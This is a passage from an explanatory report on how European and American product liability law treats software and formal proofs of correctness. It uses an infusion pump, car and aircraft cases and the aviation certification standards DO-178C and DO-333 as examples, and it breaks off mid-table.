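Hand's formula will matter much less in Europe than in the United States. Manufacturers in the European Union have owed compensation for injuries from defective products since the 1980s, even if they took all reasonable care. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly extends that duty to software from 9 December 2026. A European court hearing a claim over the infusion pump will have to decide whether the pump was defective and whether the defect caused the harm, so it will seldom need to ask what a proof would have cost.

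The directive does not mention proofs of correctness. Bernardi and colleagues list the weight of mathematical proofs in court among the topics that still need research. The VIPER lawsuit might have settled part of the question, but it never reached trial. For now, lawyers have to work out the answer from general rules.

### Where the new European law applies

The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products released on that day under neither directive. The EU corrected it in May 2026. A pump that reached the market on or before 8 December generally stays under the old rules.

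Member states must pass their own laws to implement a directive, and Germany did so in time. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a government bill, replaces Germany's previous product liability act. The parliament's website listed the vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release from the governing parties, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the bill passed that week. The main industry federation, the BDI, welcomed that the bill added no national rules of its own but objected to the inclusion of software (*Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen*, 2026).

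Austria is late in implementing the directive. The Austrian developer Januschewsky reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that the justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and that consultation closed on 12 November. By 4 December the government had not introduced a bill. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so until the law passes, an Austrian court would have to apply the existing act and read it in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows. An injured person who lost out because of the delay might have a claim against the Austrian state. Januschewsky advises developers to act as if the new rules already applied, because the directive leaves Austria little freedom over their content.

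### What the patient can claim

Article 4 of the directive includes software in its definition of a product, which settles a question that American courts still dispute. A proof has no bearing on whether software is a product. The definition matters most for stand-alone software, such as an app that calculates doses on a nurse's phone.

Only people can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. They can also recover resulting losses, such as a patient's lost wages. The hospital cannot use the directive to recover the cost of replacing its pumps, and neither the building firm that bid too low nor Delta Air Lines would have a claim under it.

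The right to compensation for destroyed or corrupted data is new, as Nicolas (2026) tells German app users in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, and it affects which proofs are useful. A maker's proof that its photo program never overwrites an existing file concerns a harm on the directive's list, but a proof that the program never leaks photos does not, because a leak neither destroys nor corrupts them. People harmed by leaks have to rely on other rules, such as data protection law.

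Article 15 prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. The pump maker's proof-based warranty excluded a sensor that misreads the syringe. That exclusion could still govern what the maker owes the hospital, but it would not bind the patient. Under Article 8, the maker is also liable for defects in every component it builds into the pump.

| What went wrong | Does the maker owe the patient compensation? | Effect of the proof |
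|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic overflow | yes, if it happened | strong evidence that it did not happen |
| Dose limit typed as 100 instead of 10 | yes | none for the maker, and the published specification helps the patient find the mistake |
| Sensor misreads the syringe | yes | helps the maker recover the money from the sensor's supplier |
| Faint decimal point on the screen | yes, if the screen was unsafe; the nurse's mistake does not reduce the amount | none |

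Under American law, a manufacturer may benefit a good deal from showing that a supplier's sensor, rather than its own code, caused the harm. This does not help it against a claim by a European patient, because the manufacturer is liable either way.

Article 15 applies to national laws as well as contracts, and Article 3 forbids member states to set stricter or looser rules than the directive's unless the directive allows it. An EU country therefore could not give makers of verified software the damage cap or immunity that some American proposals would offer, at least for the harms the directive covers. Germany has had to abolish its existing cap, as Schäfer (2026) told medical-device companies in *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts*.

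The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and publishing a proof does not affect the exemption. But a manufacturer that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's faults, as the consultancy PwC warned when it reviewed the German draft, and usually has nobody to recover the money from. A published proof is most useful to this manufacturer, because it can check before release what it is taking responsibility for. It is unclear what counts as commercial. Januschewsky suspects that a free tool on a company's website falls outside the exemption, which fits the directive's definitions, since they treat software supplied free of charge in the course of business like any other product.

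### Whether the pump is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several that the directive lists affect a maker that advertises a proof.

A court considers how the maker presents the product. A hospital patient can expect a pump to respect its dose limit anyway, but a brochure that calls the limit "mathematically proven" makes it harder for the maker to argue that occasional failures are normal. The court also considers the foreseeable effect of other products connected to the pump. Suppose the proof assumes that the hospital's network never delivers the same message twice. Networks often deliver duplicates, so a pump that doubled the dose when an order arrived twice would be defective, and the maker could not defend itself by pointing to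 the assumption. If a product is meant to prevent harm, the court must also consider any failure to do so. If the maker sold a separate monitor that cuts the motor when the dose is too high, a single missed overdose would count heavily against the maker.

A competitor's proof counts for less, since Article 7 provides that a product is not defective solely because a better one exists. A patient could not win just by showing that another company's pump had a verified dose limit and the defendant's did not.

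In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on pacemakers made by Boston Scientific, which had found that a component in some models might fail early. The court held that a patient did not have to show that their own pacemaker had the fault if it belonged to a group with a potential defect, because people who depend on such devices are entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety. If an expert found an input that made the pump's software exceed its limit, the patient could use that reasoning to argue that every pump running the same version was defective, since every copy of a program is identical.

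### Evidence and presumptions

Article 10 requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it also makes this easier, as does Article 9. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. For a verified pump, that would include the specification, the list of assumptions and probably the records of failed proof attempts.

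These documents would probably help the claimant. The patient's expert could use the list of assumptions to decide where to look for the fault, and makers of unverified software seldom have such a list to disclose. Failed attempts are ambiguous evidence, but one that ended in a note such as "limit not confirmed with clinicians" would be damaging. A maker that withholds relevant records risks a presumption that the pump was defective.

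Courts can also require a party to present its evidence in a form that is easy to understand, if the effort is proportionate. To satisfy such an order, a maker would have to explain the theorem and its conditions in ordinary language, not just hand over 600,000 lines of proof.

A maker may need its proof many years later, because patients can generally sue until ten years after the pump reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. To rely on its proof in 2036, the maker should keep the compiled program, the proof and a working copy of the checker.

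The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the harm. If the pump's record shows an order for 14 units in an hour, the proof is a weak rebuttal, because one of its assumptions must have failed.

A proof is more useful when there is no reliable record. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. Suppose that a patient received an overdose and that the candidates are a software fault, a faulty sensor and a nurse who entered the wrong dose on a perfectly clear screen. Over a pump's life, a sensor causes an overdose in 1 pump in 500 and a nurse's error does so in 1 in 100. Unverified software does so in 1 in 50. The chance that the pump was at fault is then

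(0.02 + 0.002) ÷ (0.02 + 0.002 + 0.01) ≈ 69%.

If the maker has a proof and the court accepts Rushby's figures, which put the chance of a flaw at 0.00021, it falls to

(0.00021 + 0.002) ÷ (0.00021 + 0.002 + 0.01) ≈ 18%.

If "likely" means more than half, the patient gets the presumption against the unverified pump but not against the verified one. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the dose limit itself is wrong, but an expert can check that by reading the specification. All the presumptions are rebuttable, so a maker could also use its proof to rebut one after a court had applied it.

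### How the Cyber Resilience Act feeds the presumption

Under Article 10, courts also presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. For much ordinary software, such requirements will come mainly from the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation on the security of digital products.

The Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. A claimant could later use those reports as evidence. As adopted, the Act applies its main requirements from 11 December 2027. Products must then reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities,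 and other requirements cover secure default settings and security updates.

Suppose in 2028 an attacker exploits a memory error in a home storage device and erases a family's photographs. If the family shows that the flaw was publicly known when the manufacturer released the device, the court will presume the device was defective. It will probably also presume that the defect caused the loss, because lost data is a typical result of such a flaw. A manufacturer with a valid proof of memory safety would not have shipped this flaw and could use the proof to show that it met this part of the Act. The proof would not help if the attacker had got in through a default password.

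AI tools are likely to make the requirement harder to meet without proofs, because a vendor that learns of hundreds of bugs faster than it can repair them will have trouble releasing anything without a known vulnerability. Claimants cannot base the presumption on these requirements until December 2027, although a court can consider relevant cybersecurity rules when it applies the general test of defectiveness.

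The infusion pump is outside the Act because medical devices have their own EU regulation. That regulation requires manufacturers to develop software in line with the state of the art, including "verification and validation". "Verification" here has the broad sense engineers give it, which testing and review can satisfy. If pump makers came to use proofs routinely, a patient could argue that the state of the art included them, and that a maker without one had broken a mandatory requirement.

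### The state-of-the-art defence

Article 11 lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time was not enough to discover the defect. The 1985 directive had a similar defence, which the Court of Justice interpreted in 1997 in a case the European Commission brought against the United Kingdom. The court held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what manufacturers in the industry normally knew or did. Its adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, said that a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to know, for example, about research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal.

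The directive's defence does not explicitly consider cost. Under Hand's formula, the vendor of the water-treatment program could argue that a proof at the old price would have cost $9.2 million. Under the directive, a claimant could reply that a proof attempt would have exposed the defect, so the defect was discoverable. A court might read "could be discovered" as "could be discovered at a bearable cost", but the wording gives little support for that. AI provers therefore weaken the defence for every software maker, including those that never use them.

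An English decision, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), supports the same conclusion. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions before Britain began routinely screening donated blood for the virus. The High Court held that the defence was not available once the risk was known, even if nobody could have detected the infection in a particular bag. By the same reasoning, a software maker could not use the defence by arguing that one memory error was unusually hard to find, since everyone in the industry knows that programs contain memory errors.

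The relevant period can also continue long after the sale. The directive refers to knowledge when the product reached the market or while the manufacturer controlled it, and a manufacturer that can send updates still has control. If a tool released in 2028 could find a flaw in a pump sold in 2027 that the maker can still update, the maker may lose the defence for injuries after the tool's release.

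A proof helps a maker use the defence mainly when the fault lay in something the whole field trusted, such as an unnoticed bug in a widely used checker or an unknown mismatch between a processor and its manual. Even then, some countries may not allow the defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the old directive, and the new one lets countries keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026.

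A proof would be more directly relevant to two other defences in Article 11. Under one, a maker is not liable if the defect results from compliance with legal requirements. If a regulation prescribed a dangerous formula, a proof that the program followed it exactly would establish much of the defence. But the regulation would need one clear meaning, which can be in dispute even when the rules look precise. Disputes over how the digital devices in lorry cabs should calculate drivers' working hours under EU rules have reached courts in Spain, France and Germany (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025, *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*).

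The other defence protects the supplier of a component if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to its manufacturer's instructions. Suppose a small company writes the pump's dose-limiting code. The pump maker orders a limit of 100, and the company proves that its code enforces that limit. If that limit turns out to be unsafe, the supplier has a strong defence and the pump maker pays, because the specification records the instruction and the proof shows that the supplier followed it. Suppliers may therefore have more to gain from proofs under the directive than the companies whose names are on the product. A small supplier can also protect itself by having the manufacturer waive the right to recover money from it.

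Makers of goods can normally also argue that the defect arose after the sale. Under Article 11, they cannot use this argument for software they still control, including when the defect comes from a faulty update or a missing safety update. A proof about version 4.2 does not help the maker if version 4.3 introduced the bug, or if the maker delayed an urgent fix while it repaired the proof.

### The United Kingdom's review

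Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old directive and defines a product as goods or electricity without mentioning software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025, partly because of software and AI, and planned to consult the public in 2026. While that review continues, it is uncertain whether the Act covers a dose-calculating app.

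### A proof as a promise and as evidence of care in the United States

An American patient would have several legal grounds to choose from, and a proof affects each of them differently.

A published proof could amount to an express warranty. A theorem and its explanation are statements of fact about the program, and a specification attached to the contract describes the goods. Either can become part of the basis of the bargain, but a hospital that had never opened the public repository containing the proof would have a weaker case. The theorem states that the software never orders more than 10 units an hour if the processor behaves as the model predicts. A brochure that shortens this to "proven never to overdose" makes a broader claim, and the patient's lawyer would rely on the brochure. A maker can reduce this risk by publishing the conditions next to the claim.

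In a negligence case, the maker would offer the proof as evidence of reasonable care. It would carry weight against a patient's claim of sloppy programming, but very little against a claim that nobody had tested the screen with nurses. It should also make punitive damages less likely, since those generally require something like conscious disregard for safety.

Strict liability does not depend on whether the maker was careful, and some courts keep evidence of care from the jury. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023), a man fell through a scaffold, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's refusal to admit evidence that the scaffold met industry standards. In such a court, a pump maker might be unable to use its proof to show that it was careful. It could still argue that the proof is admissible to show that the alleged bug did not exist, because that concerns the product rather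 than the maker's conduct.

### Using one maker's proof against another

Courts in many states ask whether the maker could have reduced the risk with a reasonable alternative design, and claimants usually have to show that the alternative was practical. A rival's verified pump seems like ideal evidence of this. An expert could testify that the rival had proved, before the accident and at a known cost, that its pump would not exceed its dose limit, and that the pump still worked and sold.

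The difficulty with this argument is that a proof is not a design. Two pumps that run identical code are equally safe, even if only one maker has proved the code correct. If the patient complains about an overflow, the alternative design is the same program without the overflow, and the one-line repair already shows that this was possible. The rival's proof is more relevant to whether the maker should have found the bug, which is a negligence question. It becomes evidence about design if verification led the rival to build the pump differently, for example with a small separate monitor simple enough to prove correct.

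Makers may worry that verifying a product after an accident will look like an admission. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a claimant from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect, but allows its use to show that the measure was feasible if the maker disputes this. If a maker argued at trial that nobody could verify pump software, the claimant might therefore be able to introduce the maker's own later proof. Most federal courts apply the rule only to the defendant's own measures, so it would not exclude evidence of a competitor's.

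### Whether software is a product in American law

Strict liability applies only to products, so the maker of a dose-calculating app might avoid it by arguing that the app is information or a service. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to pick and eat wild mushrooms. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It contrasted books with aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software might also be a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed for. That remark was not part of the ruling, but it fits a dose calculator well. A formal specification would make it easier to show what result the makers designed the software to produce.

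Later courts have disagreed. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a murdered man's mother sued the foundation behind a risk-scoring system that New Jersey judges used when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Another federal appeals court held that the system was not a product under the state's law, because it was neither tangible nor similar to a tangible thing and the foundation did not distribute it commercially.

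In the federal litigation over young people's use of social media, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in 2023 examined each allegedly defective feature separately rather than deciding whether a whole platform was a product. She allowed claims about features such as parental controls, which resemble locks on physical goods. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* drew a similar line, treating a chatbot as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about its words.

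Under this approach, the part of a program that engineers can specify and prove, such as arithmetic or access control, is also the part a court is most likely to treat as a product. The makers who would gain most from proofs may therefore also be the most exposed to strict liability.

### Getting the proof before a jury

Jurors cannot evaluate a machine-checked proof without help, so an expert witness has to explain it. In federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) gave judges several questions to ask about a method: whether it can be tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it. In 1999 the Supreme Court extended this approach to testimony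 by engineers. Some states use an older test that depends mainly on general acceptance in the field.

A proof checker does well on most of these questions. It applies fixed rules, and either side's expert can rerun it and get the same answer. The error rate is harder to state, and a judge could accept Rushby's figure as a rough illustration or exclude it as unsupported. The patient's lawyers could ask a second expert to run the proof through a different checker to test the maker's evidence at little cost.

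The opposing side will also want to see the program. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court let a murder defendant's experts examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program that had linked him to DNA from the scene. Its developer had argued that reading the 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. With a proof, an expert could rely on the proof checker for most of the code and concentrate on the specification and the assumptions. The maker would have to disclose enough for the expert to run the checker, and a company that treats its code as a trade secret may resist this.

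In 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. If the rule took effect, a software maker that submitted only a checker's "accepted" message could face that test.

The testimony would be most vulnerable where it moves from the theorem to the accident. The Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. An expert who testified that the patient's pump could not have given an overdose would be claiming more than the proof shows. The expert could safely say that one compiled program, under listed assumptions, never orders more than 10 units in an hour. The maker would then need other evidence, perhaps a digital fingerprint of the installed file, that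 this exact program was running on the patient's pump that day. It would also need evidence that an engineer had examined the processor and the sensor.

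## How cars, aircraft and medical devices got their liability rules

In 1955 a new American car came with terms much like those Berry found in his Adobe licence more than 40 years later. The manufacturer would replace defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles, whichever came first, and excluded every other warranty. Car makers can no longer use such terms to avoid paying the people their cars injure. Governments later wrote technical standards for cars, aircraft and medical devices, and courts had to decide whether meeting a standard protected the maker from liability. A software company that hopes a proof will protect it faces much the same question.

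### How car makers lost their disclaimers

At the start of the twentieth century, someone injured by a carelessly made product could usually sue only the business that had sold it to them. Courts made an exception for things that were dangerous by nature, such as poison. Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was driving it when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and could have found the bad wood by inspecting it. Buick argued that it owed MacPherson nothing because it had sold the car to the dealer.

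In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held that Buick owed a duty of care to Donald MacPherson, who had bought his car from a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that a manufacturer must be careful if its product will be dangerous when badly made and if it knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it. Buick's buyer was the dealer, who almost certainly would not drive the car. The same reasoning fits an infusion pump, which a hospital buys but a patient depends on.

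MacPherson still had to prove carelessness, and Helen Henningsen could not. Her husband bought her a Plymouth in May 1955. Ten days after delivery, the steering failed and the car hit a wall. The crash damaged the front so badly that nobody could tell which part had broken, and the trial judge dismissed the negligence claims. That left her claim under the implied warranty, which the manufacturer had excluded in small print on the back of the order form.

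In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce a carmaker's exclusion of implied warranties. Buyers could not negotiate the exclusion or find better terms elsewhere, because the manufacturers had adopted the same wording through a trade association whose members built nearly all American cars. The court also let Helen Henningsen sue, although only her husband had signed the contract. Mass-market software licences are similar, since few buyers read them and most vendors use the same exclusions. But the court also stressed how dangerous a defective car is, and a defect in a spreadsheet program seldom injures anyone.

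Three years later, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer's liability for injuries from a defective product does not depend on a contract. A piece of wood had flown out of William Greenman's home power tool and hit him on the forehead, and the manufacturer argued that he had waited too long to report a breach of warranty. Justice Roger Traynor held that the delay did not matter, because a manufacturer is strictly liable if it sells a product knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects, and a defect then injures somebody. This duty comes from tort law and not from the sale, so the seller cannot remove it with a contract term. In 1964 the same court applied the rule to a Ford whose brakes had failed, and treated the dealer's disclaimer as irrelevant. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow,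 adopted a similar rule in 1965.

None of these judges thought anyone could build a perfect car. Traynor wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of injuries because the injured were powerless to protect themselves. It would therefore not have helped a car maker after 1963 to argue that nobody can build a perfect car, as the software industry has long argued that nobody can write a program without bugs.

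Traynor also set the limit that matters most for software. In *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), a man lost work because the truck he had bought for his haulage business bounced violently. He recovered his money because the manufacturer had given him an express warranty. But Traynor refused to extend strict liability to purely financial losses, because a buyer can fairly accept the risk that a product will not suit his business. His opinion is one of the main sources of the economic loss rule. So the history of car disclaimers helps the patient attached to the infusion pump, but not Delta or the building firm whose program produced a low bid.

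### When a federal car standard blocks a claim

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and federal safety standards for new cars followed. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator tests some of them afterwards but does not approve each model before sale.

The Act barred states from setting a safety standard that differed from a federal one on the same aspect of performance, but it also provided that meeting a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". Under the U.S. Supreme Court's reading of the two provisions in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc* (2011), a car maker that has met every federal standard can generally still be sued, but a claim fails if it conflicts with what the regulator was trying to achieve.

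In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Court found such a conflict. Alexis Geier's 1987 Honda had no airbag when it hit a tree, and she argued that it should have had one. The 1984 federal standard let manufacturers choose between airbags and other automatic protection, such as seat belts that fastened themselves. The Department of Transportation had deliberately sought a mixture because it feared that airbags might injure children, that owners would not pay to replace them, and that the public would turn against them as it had against an earlier device that stopped a car from starting until the driver buckled up. A jury verdict holding Honda liable for not installing an airbag would have removed the choice that the standard gave manufacturers.

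Thanh Williamson died in a 2002 crash while riding in a Mazda minivan whose aisle seat had only a lap belt. Two members of her family, who wore lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. The federal standard allowed either type of belt for her seat, so Mazda relied on *Geier*. The Court rejected the defence without a dissent. The department had left the choice open mainly because it thought lap-and-shoulder belts would not be worth their cost in those seats. The Court reasoned that many safety rules rest on such a judgement, and that if it were enough to block lawsuits, no agency could set a standard that was only a minimum. It added that the department had not expected the cost to stay the same.

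A regulator might let car makers either test their brake software or prove it correct. If it did so only because proofs were expensive, *Williamson* suggests that an injured driver could still argue that the maker should have used a proof, particularly after AI had made proofs cheaper. The claim would probably fail if the regulator wanted to keep both methods in use, for instance because it distrusted relying on one kind of evidence.

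### Experts against Toyota's software

Federal standards had little influence on the best-known lawsuit over car software. In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in a 2005 Toyota Camry when the car would not slow down. It crashed into an embankment, injuring her badly and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

Instead of a cable, that Camry had a computer that read the pedal's position and opened the throttle, which feeds air to the engine. Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for Bookout and Schwarz's family, had spent many months reading Toyota's source code in a guarded room. The program ran separate tasks side by side. Barr testified that if one particular task stopped running, the throttle could stay open after the driver released the pedal, and that the same task ran several of the safety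 checks that should have caught the fault.

Barr described two ways corrupted memory could stop the task. A hardware fault could flip a single bit, or the stack, where a program keeps temporary data, could outgrow its space and overwrite adjacent memory. Toyota had estimated that the stack used at most 41% of its space, but Barr put the figure at 94%. He also criticised the code's general quality, including thousands of violations of voluntary coding rules for the car industry.

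Nobody could show that the task had stopped running on the day of the crash, because such a failure leaves no trace once the engine is off. A NASA study for the government had found no electronic cause for Toyota's reported cases of unintended acceleration. The jury nevertheless found against Toyota in October 2013 and awarded $3 million. It also decided that the company had acted with reckless disregard, which made punitive damages possible, and the parties then settled. That month a federal judge in California let a similar case go to trial although the experts could not identify the exact bug. Toyota soon began talks to settle hundreds of others.

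A proof could have let Toyota answer the claim about the stack before trial. Engineers can calculate the most stack space a compiled program will ever use, and *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that Airbus does so routinely. Toyota would still have had to answer the claim about a flipped bit, because a proof normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stores in it.

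### Tesla's Autopilot on appeal

A more recent verdict concerns a crash in which the software had not malfunctioned in any simple sense. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone, bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

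In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible (Claims Journal, 2026) in a wrongful death case and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by the defence-side law firm WSHB, describes this as the first US verdict against Tesla in a wrongful death case tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

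Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, where the case was still pending in August 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury blamed the driver most and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also asks the court in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". If the court rules that car makers need only use features that are already standard, an injured person could hardly argue that a maker should have formally verified its software before its competitors did. Judge Hand rejected that kind of reliance on industry custom in the case of the tugs without radios.

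The claim against Tesla was mostly about where the company let drivers use Autopilot, how it checked that they were paying attention and how it marketed the system. A proof that the steering code met its specification would not have rebutted those allegations. Florida legislators considered a bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems, but Electrek reports that it died in committee on 13 March.

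### Certified aircraft and the Sikkelee case

Aircraft makers face much closer supervision than car makers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an aircraft or engine before anyone can sell it, and it records the approval in a type certificate. A manufacturer cannot make significant changes to the design without further approval.

David Sikkelee died in July 2005 when his rented Cessna crashed after taking off from an airport in North Carolina. His widow blamed the carburettor, which mixes fuel with air. She alleged that engine vibration had loosened the four bolts holding its two halves together and let fuel leak out. The FAA had originally required wire to stop the bolts from loosening, but it later allowed the engine's maker, Lycoming, to use lock washers instead. An FAA representative who worked with Lycoming signed the change. By 1972 the agency had sent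 Lycoming 45 reports about the problem.

The Third Circuit's *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive Corporation* (2018) reviews the long dispute over whether the FAA's certificate protected Lycoming. A trial judge ruled that it did, because the FAA's approval showed that the engine met the federal standard of care. The appeals court reversed that ruling in 2016, finding that Congress had not created a federal standard of care for people injured by defective aircraft and that certification does not generally replace state standards.

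Lycoming then argued that it could not have obeyed state law, because it could not change a certified design on its own. The court rejected this too in 2018, because Lycoming needed clear evidence that the FAA would have refused a safer design and had none. A software company with a certified product would be in the same position if it knew of a bug and never asked permission to fix it.

Courts elsewhere have not all agreed. According to the law firm Day Pitney, the appeals court for Michigan, Ohio and two neighbouring states held that federal law displaced claims about inadequate warnings, while the courts for Pennsylvania and for Florida let product claims proceed. In 2023 the appeals court for New York revived a lawsuit over a military helicopter, but *Aviation Federal Preemption and Products Liability Standards*, by Kreindler, which represents crash victims, notes that the court has not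 squarely decided the question for civilian designs. Congress has limited how long after manufacture people can sue over small aircraft, but it has not made certification a general defence.

### How DO-178C checks aircraft software

The FAA has decided how a formal proof counts when an aircraft maker seeks approval, but it has no authority over how a jury weighs one. RTCA, an American body, and its European counterpart published the main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, in 2011. Its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods.

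The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way to show that software meets the regulations. Companies may propose another way, but those that choose DO-178C must follow it in full and cannot use the supplement on formal methods by itself. The European version, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), is nearly the same and requires any alternative to make the software equally safe.

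Engineers who follow DO-178C write high-level requirements for the software based on what the whole aircraft system needs. From those they derive low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, then write the source code and compile it. They check each product against the one before it, mostly by review, and test the compiled program against both sets of requirements, with normal and abnormal inputs.

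Aircraft software developers must also show that their tests cover every requirement and exercise the structure of the code. The more harm a failure could do, the more thoroughly the tests must exercise that structure. For Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and either the throttle is at idle or a maintenance mode is on. The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough.

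| Wheels on the ground | Throttle at idle | Maintenance mode | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | allowed |
| no | yes | no | refused |
| yes | no | no | refused |
| yes | no | yes | allowed |

The top two rows differ only in the wheels, and they have different results. The same is true of the throttle in the first and third rows and of the maintenance mode in the last two. If the programmer had added a fourth condition that no requirement mentioned, these tests would not show its effect, and somebody would have to explain why it was there.

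*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a verification tool, puts the cost of certifying a complex Level A aircraft system at $25 million or more, and at about $100 per line of code. Verifying the xv6 kernel with AI agents cost perhaps $39 a line. These figures measure different things, since the aircraft figure includes writing the software and a proof would replace only some of the testing. Still, aircraft makers already spend so much on checking that a proof can save them money, whereas for most vendors it is an extra cost.

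### What credit a proof earns under DO-333

Before DO-333, aircraft makers could offer proofs to regulators but had to justify them as an alternative method. Airbus did this for parts of the software on the A380 airliner and the A400M military transport. DO-333 made the justification unnecessary and set out which of the standard's objectives a proof can satisfy. A regulator gives certification credit when it accepts a proof in place of the review or test it would otherwise require.

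A proof can count toward the reviews, for example by showing that the low-level requirements satisfy the high-level ones, or that no two requirements contradict each other. It can also replace tests of whether the program meets its requirements. At Airbus, an engineer states in logic what each small piece of code must do, and a tool tries to prove that the code does it. The company calls this unit proof because it replaces unit tests.

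Formal methods have not replaced all testing. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a 2010 paper by Brown, Delseny and two colleagues, all of whom helped draft the supplement, says that testing "will always remain mandatory". Airbus still tests how the parts work together, how quickly they respond and how they behave on the real hardware.

In return for the credit, the applicant has to produce evidence about the proof itself. As Brown and colleagues described the draft rules:

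- The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning.
- The method must be sound, which means that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Many popular bug-finding tools fail this condition.
- The applicant must describe and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- Somebody must check that the formal statement faithfully captures the requirement as people wrote it in ordinary language.
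- If the proof concerns source code, the applicant must show that the property survives translation into the compiled program.

*ESBMC* presents DO-333 as a direct way to cut certification costs, but Moy and Ledinot show that people still prepare much of this evidence by hand. For the last condition, Airbus engineers analyse the compiler's output. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a neater approach with three tools. One proves that the source code does what it should, and CompCert, the verified compiler, preserves this in the compiled program. CompCert guarantees this only if the source code is free of certain errors, so the third tool proves that it is, which the regulator would otherwise have to take on trust.

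The applicant may also have to convince the regulator that its tools are trustworthy. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (2017), written for NASA by Wagner and Cofer of the avionics company Rockwell Collins, examines whether a regulator could assess a small proof checker instead of the large program that finds the proofs. Courts and insurers could also assess the checker instead, especially when the proof comes from an AI model that is hard to assess.

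### Four questions in place of test coverage

DO-333 also replaces the rule that tests must exercise the structure of the code, because that rule makes no sense for a proof that covers every input. The applicant must meet four objectives instead. The FAA does not regulate infusion pumps, but the pump can illustrate what each objective would require.

| Objective | What the engineers must show | For the pump |
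|---|---|---|
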